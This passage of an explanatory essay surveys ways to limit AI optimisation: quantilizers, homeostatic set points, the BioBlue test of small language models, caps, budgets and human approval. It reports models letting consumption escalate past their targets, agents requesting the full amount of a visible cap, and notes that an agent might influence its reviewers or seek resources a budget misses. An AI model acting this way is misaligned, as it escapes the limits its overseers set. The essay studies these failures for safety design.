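Doubling a quantilizer's capability may help it rank actions more accurately, but it still chooses from the same actions. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 chooses that plan at most once in 100,000. It can therefore make little use of abilities far beyond those of the people it imitates.

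The limit also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that makes twice as many decisions may do twice as much harm. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row and each becomes ten times as likely, the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely. An agent could quantilize over whole plans instead, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* offers a method for handling sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty missing from the reward.

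Quantilizing also stops limiting escalation if the trusted distribution moves with the agent. Suppose *q* is 0.25 and the agent's recent behaviour becomes the new baseline after each round. The first round selects from the top quarter of the original actions, the second from the top sixteenth and the third from the top 1/64. Expected harm could reach 64 times the original level after three rounds, and more than a million times after ten. Taylor's result doesn't cover a moving baseline, but the compounding follows from that result. Each round would still seem cautious compared with the one before. Ranked Reward compounds similarly, because its threshold follows the program's own recent scores.

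Developers could unintentionally let a model drift further with each round of training. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* points out that training from human feedback penalises a language model for moving away from a base model. If developers use each trained model as the base for the next, the penalty doesn't count any of the earlier movement. Letting the agent adjust its own threshold could cause similar trouble, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists how to let an agent do this as an open question.

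*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where people would get a distribution they can trust, and warns that they could keep improving apparent performance by accepting more risk until the agent suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. On the related worry that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to a maximiser, MIRI answers that it won't if doing so would be very unusual under the trusted distribution. This works only if the people whose actions make up the distribution rarely build maximisers.

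The choice of distribution also affects power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that many kinds of agent, including quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution (every option equally likely), tend to seek power under most goals. A distribution based on what people do should be safer, because people seldom try to seize control of large resources.

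### Set points

A thermostat treats too much heat as a failure as well as too little. Researchers call an objective of this kind *homeostatic*, after the way bodies regulate themselves. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) expresses it as a penalty:

penalty = ½ × (current level − set point)²

With a set point of 100, a level of 110 brings a penalty of 50 and a level of 120 brings a penalty of 200, so an agent that could double the level would have no reason to do so.

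This protection weakens if the agent also earns an ordinary reward for the same quantity. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes agents that subtract a weighted penalty of this kind from their task reward. Suppose each unit brings a reward of 1 and the weight is 0.1. The agent then does best at 10 units above the set point, beyond which the penalty grows faster than the reward. If greater capability doubles the reward from each unit, the agent will aim for 20 units above the set point, even though the set point itself hasn't changed.

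Random disturbances can also give an agent a reason to devote a lot of resources to precise control, which is the certainty-seeking problem again. A designer can avoid this by penalising only deviations beyond a certain size.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep to such set points. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model chose how much to consume, which raised a level that also moved at random. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed. Whenever the level was more than ten away from its target, the model lost ten points for each unit of the difference. The models saw these scores as text and weren't trained on them.

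Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control, but with two independent levels they often managed well for a while and then let one grow out of control. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption on one side by five at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. The level ended 10,978 above its target of 100. Near the end, the model was earning about 300 points for consumption at most steps and losing more than 100,000 for the overshoot.

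The model's consumption escalated in this run even though its target never moved. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating patterns in their own earlier answers, or falling back on maximising when uncertain. The steady increases of five fit the first explanation better. In another run, the model counted down from 10 to 3 in its consumption, although the level was more than 200 above its target and the right answer was zero at each of those steps.

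Both were small models from 2024, so these failures may not apply to current models. Some larger models of that generation showed more restraint in a related task. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of agents shared a simulated fishery. Agents using GPT-4o mini exhausted it within a month or two, while those using GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 kept it going for all twelve months.

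Designers can also put the regulator outside the language model. *Gubernaut* (2026) wraps a model in fixed code that tracks numerical signals about the conversation, including how much the agent repeats itself. The code is meant to keep the agent's replies restrained in hostile conversations, but a similar controller might detect consumption rising by five at every step. Another model supplies most of the signals, so the fixed code can still act on wrong ones.

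### When the target has to move

People often want an agent to keep improving, so a fixed target isn't enough. They could still cap the target, move it equally far up and down, limit the agent's budget or approve each increase themselves.

The table applies these rules to the earlier ten-percent stretch, in which the agent starts at 100 and closes half the gap each round. As before, gaining one more point takes one unit of computing at the start, and this amount doubles with every 50 points. Doubled capability means the agent can close the whole gap and needs half as much computing for each point.

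| Rule | Performance after 50 rounds | With doubled capability |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | about 1,147 | about 11,739 |
| The target can't exceed 200 | 200 | 200 |
| The target rises 10 points after success and falls 10 after failure | 103 to 107 | 600 |
| The agent can use at most 5 units of computing a round | about 208 | about 249 |
| People approve a new 10% stretch every ten rounds | about 161 | about 161 |

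A cap is simple, but the designer has to know in advance how much is enough. The agent stops at 200 even if further progress would be easy and useful. A cap can also lead agents that need less to request the full amount. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), language-model agents requested shares of a common resource. When their aim was everyone's total welfare, 16 of 256 requests from agents with modest needs matched a visible cap exactly, compared with 2 of 256 when the agents couldn't see the cap.

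For GPT-4.1 Mini, average efficiency in that study was 83% without a cap, 90% with a visible cap and 96% with a hidden one. Raising the price as demand grew gave 97%. The paper describes these comparisons as exploratory, so the small difference between pricing and the hidden cap may not mean much.

Raising the target after each success and lowering it by the same amount after each failure prevents ratcheting only as long as the agent sometimes fails, because each failure cancels the increase from an earlier success. In the example, this rule keeps the weaker agent slightly above its starting level. But an agent that can close the whole gap never fails, so its target never falls and it climbs ten points a round.

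A budget limits resources directly. Without one, the agent in the first row uses about 145 million units of computing to reach 1,147, while the agent with a budget uses 250 in total. Doubling the budgeted agent's capability adds about 40 points without using more computing. But an agent with a budget can't make an improvement that needs a lot of resources at once unless it can save up for it. It may also look for resources that the budget doesn't count.

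If people must approve each new target, the pace of improvement depends on how quickly they review. The agent gets close to each target within a few rounds and then waits, and the faster the rounds are, the more progress it loses by waiting. Reviewers can also cause the ratcheting they are supposed to prevent, as Soviet planners did when they raised a factory's target after a good year. And if the agent gains from a higher target, it has a reason to influence the reviewers.

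### Would competition remove the limits?

Developers who limit their agents may lose business to those who don't. SatisfIA assumes that the economic and military value of advanced AI makes its development inevitable. If so, the same value would tempt a developer to remove a cap as soon as a rival's agent did better. Similarly, in Napel's bargaining simulations, players who were slow to lower their targets earned more on average.

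The table exaggerates this advantage because it ignores how much computing the unlimited agent uses. As in the earlier calculations, a rival that won't use more than 8 units of computing on a point stops at 250. It leads the budgeted agent by about 42 points and has used about twice as much computing. Competition would favour this rival over one that used 145 million units to reach 1,147.

But the rival's stopping point rises as computing gets cheaper. In this example, it rises another 50 points each time the price halves, so competition can keep pushing performance up even if every developer stops where further improvement is no longer worth the cost.

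How much a limit hurts an agent's competitiveness also depends on the task. A heating system that keeps a room at 20 degrees loses no customers to one that could reach 200, but investors may well abandon a trading program that stops at a fixed profit. In such markets, a limit would probably last only if it applied to every competitor and outsiders could check it. Budgets are better suited to this because outsiders can measure how much computing an agent uses more easily than they can find out what target it is pursuing.
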